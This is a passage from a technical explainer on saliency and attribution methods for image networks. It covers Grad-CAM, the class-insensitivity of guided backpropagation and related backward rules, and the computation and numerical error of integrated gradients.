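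α_k = average over (i, j) of ∂S_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j))

Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their responses are 4 and 5, the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1. Where they are 1 and 6, the sum is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which is set to zero. Evidence against the class can therefore cancel evidence for it, whereas guided backpropagation discards negative signals before they can cancel positive ones.

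The map is coarse because the last grid is small. In the 2014 ImageNet network, the grid is 6 by 6, so each value would cover a block about 37 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. Guided Grad-CAM interpolates the coarse map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the coarse map for "dog" should be close to zero over the cat and remove the cat's outline from the product. Within the dog, the coarse map varies only gradually, so the fine detail, including any errors, comes almost entirely from guided backpropagation.

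In tests by Arras and colleagues, Grad-CAM did very poorly by itself and Guided Grad-CAM did fairly well. They attributed most of the improvement to guided backpropagation. They excluded cases where the Grad-CAM map was zero everywhere, which would make the Guided Grad-CAM map zero too. Their results also depended on whether they took the responses before or after the last convolutional layer's ReLU, a choice that users of Guided Grad-CAM have to make.

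The multiplication only makes sense if positions in the chosen layer correspond to positions in the photograph, according to a note in Captum's code. A convolutional network preserves this correspondence, but a vision transformer represents the image as a list of patches, which users have to arrange back into a grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to these transformers. Most didn't fully explain how they had adapted the method, such as which layer they used and how they rebuilt the grid.

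## Why guided backpropagation redraws the input image

Guided backpropagation isn't class-sensitive. Its map looks like a sketch of the photograph and hardly changes when the user chooses a different class score to explain. Several researchers have given different mathematical explanations for this, but all of them give a central role to the removal of negative signals in the backward pass.

### Almost the same map for every class

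In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much the starting point of the backward pass matters. Using AlexNet, they compared the deconvnet, the plain gradient, and a hybrid that treats ReLUs as guided backpropagation does. For each photograph, they ran one forward pass, recorded the active ReLUs and pooling switches, and then ran backward passes from the most active unit in a layer, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed between starting points, particularly when the backward pass started near the network's output.

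So the record of the forward pass determines most of the picture. It contains only where filters responded, not how strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. Replacing the true strengths with random ones but keeping the positions leaves the edges in the image recognisable.

The maps can still help find objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 ImageNet photographs, and measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. With AlexNet, the overlap was 55.6 per cent for the hybrid method, 57.1 per cent for the plain gradient and 48.3 per cent for the deconvnet. Using the same blob for every photograph gave 46.3 per cent. The hybrid and the gradient both highlighted whatever object the network had detected, regardless of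 which class unit the backward pass started from.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, by Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), reports a similar experiment on VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps were almost the same whichever logit was used, while the gradient map changed greatly. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues also measured the distance between each method's maps for two randomly chosen classes. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods, and in the trained network it was smallest for guided backpropagation.

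The two studies disagree about the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi as finding it class-sensitive, but Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that its pictures also barely changed. *There and Back Again*, citing earlier work, also describes all three methods as tending to be class-insensitive. The studies may disagree because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared pictures by eye, and two noisy maps can look alike even if their pixel values differ.

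A large distance between two maps doesn't mean that either map marks the right pixels. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the distance between gradient maps was also large in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) reports another misleading distance, for Deep Taylor Decomposition. That method often produced identical maps for two classes, but when one class had a negative logit, its map was blank. The distance between the blank map and an ordinary one was large, although the method wasn't distinguishing the evidence for the two classes.

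### Recovering an image from random filters

Nie and colleagues' explanation starts with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by a dense layer that computes the logits. They call it a three-layer network because they count the input as a layer. The logit for class k is

S_k = Σ_i Σ_j V_k(i, j) · max(0, w_i · y_j)

where y_j is the j-th patch of the image, w_i is the i-th filter, and V_k(i, j) is the output weight that connects this filter's response at this patch to class k. Each weight is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

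In the backward pass, the signal that arrives at each ReLU is the output weight. Guided backpropagation keeps it only if it is positive and the filter fired on the patch, meaning that its response was positive. It then multiplies the signal by the filter. Writing V_i for the output weights at a single patch y, the patch receives

g(y) = Σ_i max(0, V_i) · 1[w_i · y > 0] · w_i

To see what this sum does, take a two-pixel patch, y = (1, 0), and four filters, A = (1, 2), B = (1, −2), C = (2, 1) and D = (2, −1). All four fire on the patch. Suppose their output weights are 1, −1, −1 and 1 for "cat", and −1, 1, 1 and −1 for "dog".

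| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | A − B − C + D = (0, 2) | −A + B + C − D = (0, −2) |
| Guided backpropagation | A + D = (3, 1) | B + C = (3, −1) |

The two gradients are exact opposites, but both guided backpropagation results point mostly in the direction of the patch. This is because every filter that fires has a positive component in that direction, and guided backpropagation only adds such filters together.

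With many filters, what remains of the difference between the classes averages out. Each filter can be split into a component along y and components at right angles to it. Whether the filter fires depends only on the component along y, so the other components are positive as often as negative and average zero. The component along y counts only when it is positive. Averaged over all filters, with a zero for each one that doesn't fire, the filter term is

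average of 1[w · y > 0] · w = c/√(2π) · y/|y|

where |y| is the length of the patch as a vector, the square root of its summed squared pixel values. The average of max(0, V) is also c/√(2π), for every class. The output weights and filters are independent, so the two averages can be multiplied, and with N filters the result is

g(y) ≈ N · c²/(2π) · y/|y|

Guided backpropagation therefore returns a scaled copy of each patch. Adding these overlapping copies in their original positions gives approximately the input image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. This result is Nie and colleagues' Theorem 1.

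Dividing by |y| scales every patch to the same length, so the proof also needs the patches to have equal lengths to begin with. Nie and colleagues assume this in their appendix, where they also ignore the image's borders. Real photographs have bright and dark patches, so their patch lengths differ. Without the assumption, the formula multiplies each pixel by the sum of 1/|y| over the patches that contain it. This makes faint regions relatively stronger than in the photograph, but the result should still be recognisable. In the paper's acknowledgements, Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in the proof of this theorem, but they don't describe the error.

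The number of filters needed for an accurate copy grows with the number of values in a patch. A 3 by 3 colour patch has 27 values, and Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters would keep the error below 0.1. A unit in a dense layer connected directly to the image takes every pixel value as input, so a dense network would need far more units. The maps look so good partly because convolutional networks use small patches.

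### Why the gradient gives noise and pooling rescues the deconvnet

The plain gradient keeps both positive and negative output weights, which average to zero, so the copies of the patch cancel and mostly random fluctuations remain. In their Theorem 2, Nie and colleagues describe the gradient map of the random network as approximately Gaussian noise. In their derivation, a faint trace of the image remains in the noise, but it is too weak to matter for an image of ordinary size. Noise is a reasonable result because a network with random weights has learned nothing about cats.

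The deconvnet also gives noise in this network, but for a different reason. It adds up the filters with positive output weights, whether or not they fired on the patch. These filters point in all directions and average to zero.

Max-pooling changes this. If at least one response in a pooling region is positive, the maximum must come from a position where the filter fired. The switches send the deconvnet's signal to that position, so they do roughly the same job as guided backpropagation's check on the forward input. The match is imperfect because a pooling region may contain no positive response, and a position where the filter fired may not hold the maximum. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches cause the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

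The analysis extends to deeper random networks because the signal arriving at the lowest ReLUs is still approximately Gaussian with mean zero. Guided backpropagation removes the negative half of that signal, and the rest of the argument is the same.

### Testing the theory on random networks

To test the theory, Nie and colleagues gave a photograph of a tabby cat to a network with random weights and 256 filters, each 7 by 7 by 3. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. When they added max-pooling, the cat appeared in the deconvnet's picture too. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

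They then replaced the convolutional layer with a dense one. With 4,096 hidden units, all three methods gave noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units, guided backpropagation gave a worse picture than in a convolutional network with 64 filters. The dense network received a smaller image, 64 by 64 pixels, because larger ones needed too much computation. A smaller image should have made recovery easier, so the result supports the claim that small patches matter.

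### What training changes

Trained filters aren't drawn at random, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. A patch of plain sky activates few of the edge-detecting filters in the first layer, so it gets little or no signal back. Later convolutional layers filter out more patches. Nie and colleagues describe a trained network's map as a partial recovery of the image.

They tested this by mixing trained and random weights in VGG-16. First, they loaded trained weights into every layer up to a chosen one and left the later layers random. As the number of trained convolutional layers increased, more of the background disappeared from the guided backpropagation map. Once the trained weights reached the last block of convolutional layers, also loading trained weights into the dense layers, which combine the detected features into class scores, made almost no difference.

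They also randomised one layer at a time in the trained network. Randomising the first layer gave a blurry map. Randomising a layer in the third block gave a clean map that kept much of the background, and randomising one in the fifth block gave a clean map without background. The early convolutional layers therefore had the most influence on the map.

An adversarial example, an image changed slightly to make a network misclassify it, gave a similar result. VGG-16 classified an altered photograph of a panda as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed nearly the same, as expected from methods that copy the image.

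Nie and colleagues conclude that the recovered image is unrelated to the network's decision. Their experiments suggest a weaker conclusion, because the trained convolutional layers determine which patches remain in the map, and the decision also depends on those layers. Guided backpropagation removed background that was kept by a simple edge detector, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The map doesn't show how the network weighted the remaining patches for one class rather than another.

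The argument that this holds in trained networks is also less rigorous than the theorem. Nie and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights of two units in VGG-16's first dense layer and found that they had nearly the same shape. They inferred that any two units in this layer would send nearly the same picture back to the pixels. But a histogram doesn't show which positions the large weights connect to, so two units with identical histograms could respond to different parts of the image. The measured distances between maps are better evidence than the histograms.

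### How signals lose their direction

Other methods share this problem. In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that most of the modified backpropagation methods they examined lose information from the upper layers. Their main theorem concerns the z⁺ rule, which Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all use. Under this rule, a unit divides its backward signal among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions. If three lower units contributed 3, 1 and −2 to its input, they receive three quarters, one quarter and none of the signal.

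The rule for a whole layer can be written as a matrix, with one column for each upper unit that lists the shares it passes down. No entry is negative. Suppose a network has two units in every layer, and each layer divides the signal according to

A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first upper unit passes down 0.7 and 0.3 of its signal, and the second passes down 0.4 and 0.6. Explaining class 1 starts with the signal (1, 0), and explaining class 2 starts with (0, 1).

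| Layers passed | Signal for class 1 | Signal for class 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.838 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.984 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.999 |

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. For the two signals, it starts at 0 and is close to 1 after three layers, because each layer mixes its inputs using only positive weights, which pulls the signals closer together. Negative weights can prevent this. For example, the matrix [1 −1; 1 1] keeps the two signals at right angles through any number of layers.

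Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of infinitely many non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. Multiplying any starting signal by this matrix gives a multiple of that vector, so the class can change only the map's scale or sign, and the scale is lost when software adjusts the map for display. The proof assumes that the sequence of matrices approaches a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles.

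The speed of convergence matters because real networks have a finite number of layers. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with roughly the layer sizes of VGG-16. Positive matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns of the product were identical to within rounding error. Convolutions slow convergence because each unit passes its signal only to nearby positions. For 1 by 1 convolutions, the signals converge separately at each position, so the class can still affect which parts of the map are bright.

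### The cosine test and the methods that fail it

Sixt and colleagues turned this idea into a test that works for any backward rule. They replaced the backward signal at a chosen layer with two random vectors, passed both down through the network, and computed the cosine similarity between them at every lower layer. If the similarity rises towards 1, the lower layers are discarding the difference between them. They used 200 images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

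Nearly every modified backpropagation method tested converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. These included guided backpropagation, the deconvnet, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution and the common versions of LRP. One LRP version that gives more weight to negative contributions converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier. Another, equivalent to gradient times input in ordinary ReLU networks, didn't converge.

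They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, using a structural similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The converging methods also failed the weight-randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues introduced.

For guided backpropagation, these results are only empirical. Its matrices contain negative weights, and it sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU, so the map isn't a linear function of the starting signal and the rank-1 theorem doesn't apply. Sixt and colleagues describe guided backpropagation's failure as a different kind and cite Nie and colleagues' analysis to explain it.

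DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method in their main comparison to pass. It measures how each unit's activation differs from its activation on a reference input, and it tracks positive and negative contributions separately. But the two mix at linear layers, where a negative weight turns a negative signal into a positive contribution and a positive signal into a negative one. To check that this mixing was why DeepLIFT passed, Sixt and colleagues removed it. The altered method converged, as their theory had predicted.

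A related method, RectGrad, has produced conflicting results. It passes a signal through a ReLU only if the signal times the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, which introduced RectGrad, proves that with a threshold of zero it is equivalent to guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative results set to zero. The paper also reports, based on tests with adversarial attacks, that higher thresholds make the maps class-sensitive. But Sixt and colleagues found that RectGrad still converged at the recommended threshold, which removes 98 per cent of the signal values.

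Other researchers have tried to restore class sensitivity by changing only the last layers or by subtracting one class's map from another's. Sixt and colleagues found that such changes make maps more class-sensitive but don't change the convergence in the lower layers. With one combination of LRP rules on VGG-16, changing the class could brighten or darken whole regions but couldn't change the details within them. Guided Grad-CAM has a similar limitation, and the coarse Grad-CAM map it uses may not distinguish classes reliably either. *CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods, the family to which Grad-CAM belongs, also produce nearly identical maps for different classes.

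### The alignment explanation

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proposed a single explanation for guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP with the z⁺ rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition. They define alignment as the cosine similarity between a map and the input image. All four methods drop some terms from the backward pass, which brings the signal closer to the layer's activations.

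Guided backpropagation removes negative backward signals. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so removing these signals can never lower the sum of each activation multiplied by its signal. Suppose two units have activations of 2 and 1 and receive backward signals of −1 and 3. The sum is −2 + 3 = 1, and removing the negative signal raises it to 3.

The effect builds up from layer to layer. Zheng and colleagues proved that if the signal arriving at a hidden layer is already aligned with that layer's activations, the result below it will be at least as well aligned with the input as if the signal had been random. The proof assumes that the units' weight vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. They found that this was approximately true in a random VGG-16 and less true in the trained network, whose maps were also less aligned with the input.

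One test used a modified rule in the top layers of VGG-16 and the plain gradient in the rest. The map looked more like the photograph as more layers used the modified rule. Another test started the backward pass from only the largest or only the smallest positive activations in a layer. The two resulting maps differed when the starting layer was near the input, but the difference disappeared for higher layers.

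Nie and colleagues' theorem assumes that the random weights are Gaussian, whereas Zheng and colleagues' account only assumes that they have a mean of zero and are isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. Zheng and colleagues compared Gaussian weights with isotropic weights drawn from a ring and with weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions over others. The ring weights did about as well as the Gaussian weights, and the evenly drawn weights did clearly worse. This shows that Nie and colleagues' theorem can be generalised. Zheng and colleagues present the result as evidence against the earlier theory, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers Gaussian weights.

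Zheng and colleagues also tried to distinguish their account from the rank-1 argument. They removed most of the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16 instead of randomising them. In a dense layer, for example, they kept only 0.25 per cent of the inputs. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random weights had left them largely unchanged. Zheng and colleagues say that, under the rank-1 argument, no change to the top layers should matter. But removing weights fills the matrices with zeros, and Sixt and colleagues' theorem explicitly excludes some matrices with zero columns or columns at right angles. The experiment shows that the upper layers can affect the map, but it doesn't clearly refute the theorem.

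Nie and colleagues regard guided backpropagation maps as image recovery, while Zheng and colleagues argue that they show which information from the input the network uses, rather than how much each pixel contributed. To support this, Zheng and colleagues fed the maps back into a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the evidence for its original decision changed. The change varied widely between images, and the network's original predictions were more often correct when the change was small. This suggests that the maps keep information relevant to classification. But a map that preserves an object's outline might let the network recognise the object whichever class the map was meant to explain, so the result doesn't rule out that the maps are insensitive to class.

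## How integrated gradients are computed

Integrated gradients (IG) runs the ordinary backward pass on many inputs instead of one. These inputs lie on a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. IG averages their gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the actual input and the baseline.

### A function that goes flat

Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the method with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

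f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x can have caused the rise. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both attribute none of the rise to x.

IG averages the slope from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

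### The formula and why the attributions add up

For a network output F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The number α marks a position on the line, with the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. If the baseline is a black image, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30 per cent of its brightness. Since α covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average slope for feature i along the line. Multiplying this slope by the factor in front gives the feature's contribution, like multiplying by the amount invested in the earlier example. A pixel with a value of 0.8, a baseline of 0 and an average slope of 0.5 has an attribution of 0.4. A pixel that equals its baseline value always gets zero, which is one reason the choice of baseline matters.

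IG satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. To prove this, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α. As α increases, each feature changes at the constant rate x_i − x′_i, so the chain rule gives

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0). Therefore

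Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, forming a kink. Kinks don't affect the integral if the path crosses them only at isolated points. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, therefore assume that the derivatives exist almost everywhere along the path. But a path can also run along a kink. For F = max(x₁, x₂), every point on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on one. The attributions should still total 1, but the split between x₁ and x₂ depends on which slope the software uses at a tie.

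### The algorithm

Networks have no convenient formula for the integral, so software approximates it with a sum:

1. Choose an output, a baseline and a number of steps m.
2. Create m inputs along the line, at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the output for each of them, in batches.
4. Average the m gradients feature by feature.
5. Multiply the average by the input minus the baseline.
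6. Add up the attributions and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m and repeat.

IG doesn't depend on the type of activation function, so it works on networks with GELUs or attention without the decisions that guided backpropagation requires about how to handle them. It takes more computation, because 100 steps need 100 gradients, while guided backpropagation needs one backward pass.

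### Errors from a finite number of steps

The sum in the 2017 paper takes the gradient at the right-hand end of each step. For the flat function with 4 steps, it uses the slopes at x = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The first slope is 1 and the others are 0, if the software follows the usual convention that a ReLU has a slope of zero at its kink. The average slope is 1/4, so the attribution is 0.5, half the correct value. With 100 steps, the attribution is 0.98.

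Other rules take the gradient at the left-hand end or the midpoint of each step. The trapezoidal rule averages the left-hand and right-hand results. The correct answer in every column below is 1.

| Rule | 4 steps | 5 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Left-hand | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Midpoint | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Trapezoidal | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

No rule is best for every number of steps. The midpoint rule is exact with 4 steps because the kink falls between two steps. With 5 steps, the kink falls in the middle of one, and the midpoint rule does no better than the right-hand sum.

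If the gradient changes smoothly, the error of the right-hand sum has an upper limit proportional to 1/m, according to *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026). The gradient of a ReLU network jumps, so this limit doesn't strictly apply. In the example, though, the right-hand error still falls in proportion to 1/m, from 0.5 at 4 steps to 0.02 at 100 steps.

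### How many steps are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5 per cent of the correct value. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. Later results on image networks mostly fall between 20 and 300. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 steps sufficient for AlexNet when compared with a 300-step result. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and the correct total for Inception-v3 on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The average gap was 71 per cent of the total with 16 steps, 37 per cent with 32, 17 per cent with 64 and 6.6 per cent with 128.

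Language models can need many more steps. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) ran IG on 100 news articles with a large version of the language model BERT. The error fell below 5 per cent within 100 steps for more than 60 articles, and within 1,000 steps for 98. But some articles had errors above 700 per cent even with 5,000 steps, and adding steps sometimes increased the error. They attribute this to the gradient, which was close to zero along most of the path and large in a few narrow places that evenly spaced steps can miss. They recommend increasing the number of steps separately for each input until the error is small. Their count may be optimistic because it records the first time the error drops below 5 per cent, which can happen by chance when the error fluctuates.

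A correct sum also doesn't guarantee correct attributions. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the sum equals the numerical integration errors of all features added together. If one pixel's attribution is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, the errors cancel and the gap is zero. The check therefore gives only a lower bound on the total error, as Swain and Singhi point out.

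In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured the hidden error by computing IG exactly. A network of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling is linear on each of many short segments of the path, so its gradient is constant on each segment. They located the ends of the segments, computed one gradient per segment and weighted it by the segment's length. On three CIFAR-10 networks, ordinary approximations differed from the exact values by 24 to 45 per cent on average, even with enough steps for the attributions to add up approximately.

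The exact method needed between about 2,600 and 14,100 gradients per image. Getting the attributions themselves within 5 per cent took far fewer, about 140 to 280 with the right-hand sum and 90 to 220 with the trapezoidal rule. The figures for these two rules exclude images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule was worse for some images, but Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend it as the default. The exact method doesn't work on networks with attention or layer normalisation, because those operations aren't piecewise linear.

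### Placing the steps

Software can place more of its steps where the gradient changes quickly, instead of adding steps, and weight each gradient by the width of its step. For Inception-v3 and a path that starts from black, Swain and Singhi found that the gradient changed fastest at about α = 0.1, roughly when the image became bright enough for the network to recognise. They estimated the best positions from 200 photographs and reused those positions for all the others. With 16 steps, the average gap in the sum fell from 71 to 40 per cent. With 128 steps it hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.5 per cent, so good placement mainly helps when computing time is limited.

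*Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) also reached each error tolerance faster with uneven steps than with even ones. Both methods approximate the same integral, so with enough steps they give the same map as ordinary IG.

### Gradients from the flat part of the path

IG is meant to solve saturation, the problem that the gradient is nearly zero once the score has levelled off. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), an earlier paper on the method, gives an example from GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The network classified a photograph as "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994, but the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997, so the highlighted pixels hadn't supported the prediction.

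They then took thirty photographs and raised the brightness of each from zero to its normal level. The probability had levelled off by about 20 per cent brightness for most of them. The logits levelled off too, so softmax wasn't the only cause. For the reflex camera, the gradients at low brightness were much larger and fell mainly on the camera. This suggested that an average over the whole path would mostly reflect the part where the score was rising.

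Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tested this assumption and found that it was often wrong. They split the path where the logit had completed 90 per cent of its rise. On average, that point was at α = 0.28 in Inception-v3, 0.38 in ResNet-50 and 0.49 in VGG-19. By completeness, the attributions from the flat part after that point add up to only 10 per cent of the total. But as vectors they were 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as those from the rising part, averaged over 2,500 photographs.

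The flat part of the path can add little to the total and still change the attributions a lot, because positive and negative attributions cancel in the sum. Suppose the rising part gives two pixels 0.6 and 0.3, and the flat part gives them 2.0 and −1.9. The flat part adds only 0.1 to the total, but the final attributions are 2.6 and −1.6, very different from the values from the rising part. Gradients in the flat part are smaller at each point, but they aren't zero, and they are summed over more points.

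Miglani and colleagues proposed using only the rising part of the path, which gave less noisy maps. They also removed pixels in order of attribution and measured how much more the score fell when removing the highest-ranked pixels first than when removing the lowest-ranked first. On Inception-v3, this difference was 0.284 for the rising part, 0.249 for full IG and 0.157 for the flat part, and the order was the same on the other two networks. Removing pixels creates unnatural images, so this is only indirect evidence that the rising part gives better attributions.

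Stopping early also changes what the map explains. Integrating over only the rising part of the path gives the same map as ordinary IG for the faded image where the path stops. The map is therefore a complete attribution for the faded image's score, and it is useful for the original photograph only if the network recognises both images in the same way.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise concentrates on the region where the logit changes fastest. In one example, the gradient at α = 0.02 alone gave a convincing map. But giving some parts of the path more weight in the integral, rather than just more steps, generally breaks completeness, as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows.

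### Logit or probability

As with the plain gradient, an IG map can change depending on whether it explains a logit or a probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, start from the derivative of softmax. If z_i is the logit of class i and y_i its probability, then for any input x

∂y_c/∂x = y_c · Σ_i (1[i = c] − y_i) · ∂z_i/∂x

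Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and a pixel raises both logits with a slope of 2. The gradient of the cat logit is 2, but the gradient of the cat probability is 0.9 × (0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 2) = 0, because raising both logits equally doesn't change the probabilities.

This makes logit maps open to manipulation. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds the same quantity, which depends on one corner of the last pooling layer, to every logit of a network. The network's probabilities stay the same. Grad-CAM maps based on logits became strongly distorted, while those based on probabilities didn't change. The experiment used Grad-CAM, but the same trick would work on IG, since the attributions of the added quantity would appear in every class's logit map.

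Lerma and Lucas recommend using probabilities as the output for IG. IG includes gradients from before the probability saturates, so saturation, the usual objection to probabilities, is less of a problem. Using probabilities may even reduce the influence of the flat part of the path. Miglani and colleagues note that softmax multiplies the gradient of a class's own logit by y(1 − y), where y is the class's probability. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. If the probability levels off well below 1, the factor stays large and the flat part still influences the attributions.

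However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports experiments in which methods based on integration did better with logits than with probabilities. The choice also depends on what the map is meant to explain. A logit map shows what raised the raw score for "gazelle", while a probability map shows what raised that score relative to the scores for the other classes.

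### The first applications

Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to five kinds of network. On GoogLeNet, they judged its maps better than those from gradient times input at picking out distinctive features of the photographs. In the 2016 paper, they measured how much of each map fell inside hand-drawn boxes around the objects. This share was larger for IG than for the plain gradient in 82 of 100 photographs.

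For a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the attributions concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. They were positive around the edges of the spots and negative inside, which suggests that the network relied on the boundaries. For a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs, IG highlighted sensible phrases such as "how many", but also the name "charles", which the network treated as evidence for a yes-or-no question. In the translation network, IG linked the German "Morgen" mostly to the English "morning".

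In the chemistry application, the networks predict whether a molecule will be active against a target such as a protein, which helps chemists search for drugs. Their input describes each atom by its type, and each pair of atoms by the bond between them or by their distance in the molecule. The baseline sets all these features to zero. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 per cent of the prediction and all other pairs −3 per cent.

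In a version of the network called W1N2, the carbon atoms at positions 2, 3, 14, 15 and 16 of the same molecule all had exactly the same attribution, 0.0043, although they had different neighbours. For example, carbon 3 was attached to an oxygen atom and carbon 2 wasn't, a difference that a chemist would expect to matter.

Sundararajan and colleagues traced the problem to the architecture of W1N2, whose single convolutional layer wasn't enough to combine the features of atoms with those of their neighbours. Any two atoms of the same type, with the same number of each type of bond, therefore contributed identically to the output. Networks with two or more convolutional layers didn't have this fault.

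W1N2 still predicted well, so accuracy alone wouldn't have exposed the fault. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that an atom's type and bonds reveal much about its neighbours. For instance, a double bond from a carbon atom always led to another carbon or an oxygen. So a simpler model that treats the molecule as a "bag of atoms" might predict just as well.

This case is stronger evidence than a map that merely looks sensible, because the architecture confirmed what the attributions suggested. But it doesn't show that IG was necessary, since two atoms that a network treats identically also have identical plain gradients.

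### What the attributions leave out

An attribution gives each feature one number, so it can't show that two features matter only in combination. Compare two functions:

F = x₁ · x₂
G = 1.5x₁ + x₂

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3), both outputs are 6, and IG gives each feature 3 in both cases. But setting x₁ to zero reduces F to 0 and G only to 3. The attributions don't show that F depends on the two features together, while G adds their separate contributions. As an example of such an interaction, Sundararajan and colleagues describe a molecule that binds to its target only if it has certain atoms and certain bonds between them. They also warn that when features usually occur together, a network may rely on either one or on both, and the attributions will reflect this even if it makes little sense to a person.

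IG also doesn't show how a network reaches its output, though extensions of the method partly do. Conductance, which Lundstrom and colleagues describe, measures how much of the attribution flows through a particular unit inside the network. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the change in output among whole paths from the input to the output. In a test on 1,012 images of the digit 3, the contributions summed to within 1 per cent of the correct total with as few as 8 steps.

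## The axioms, and which method satisfies them

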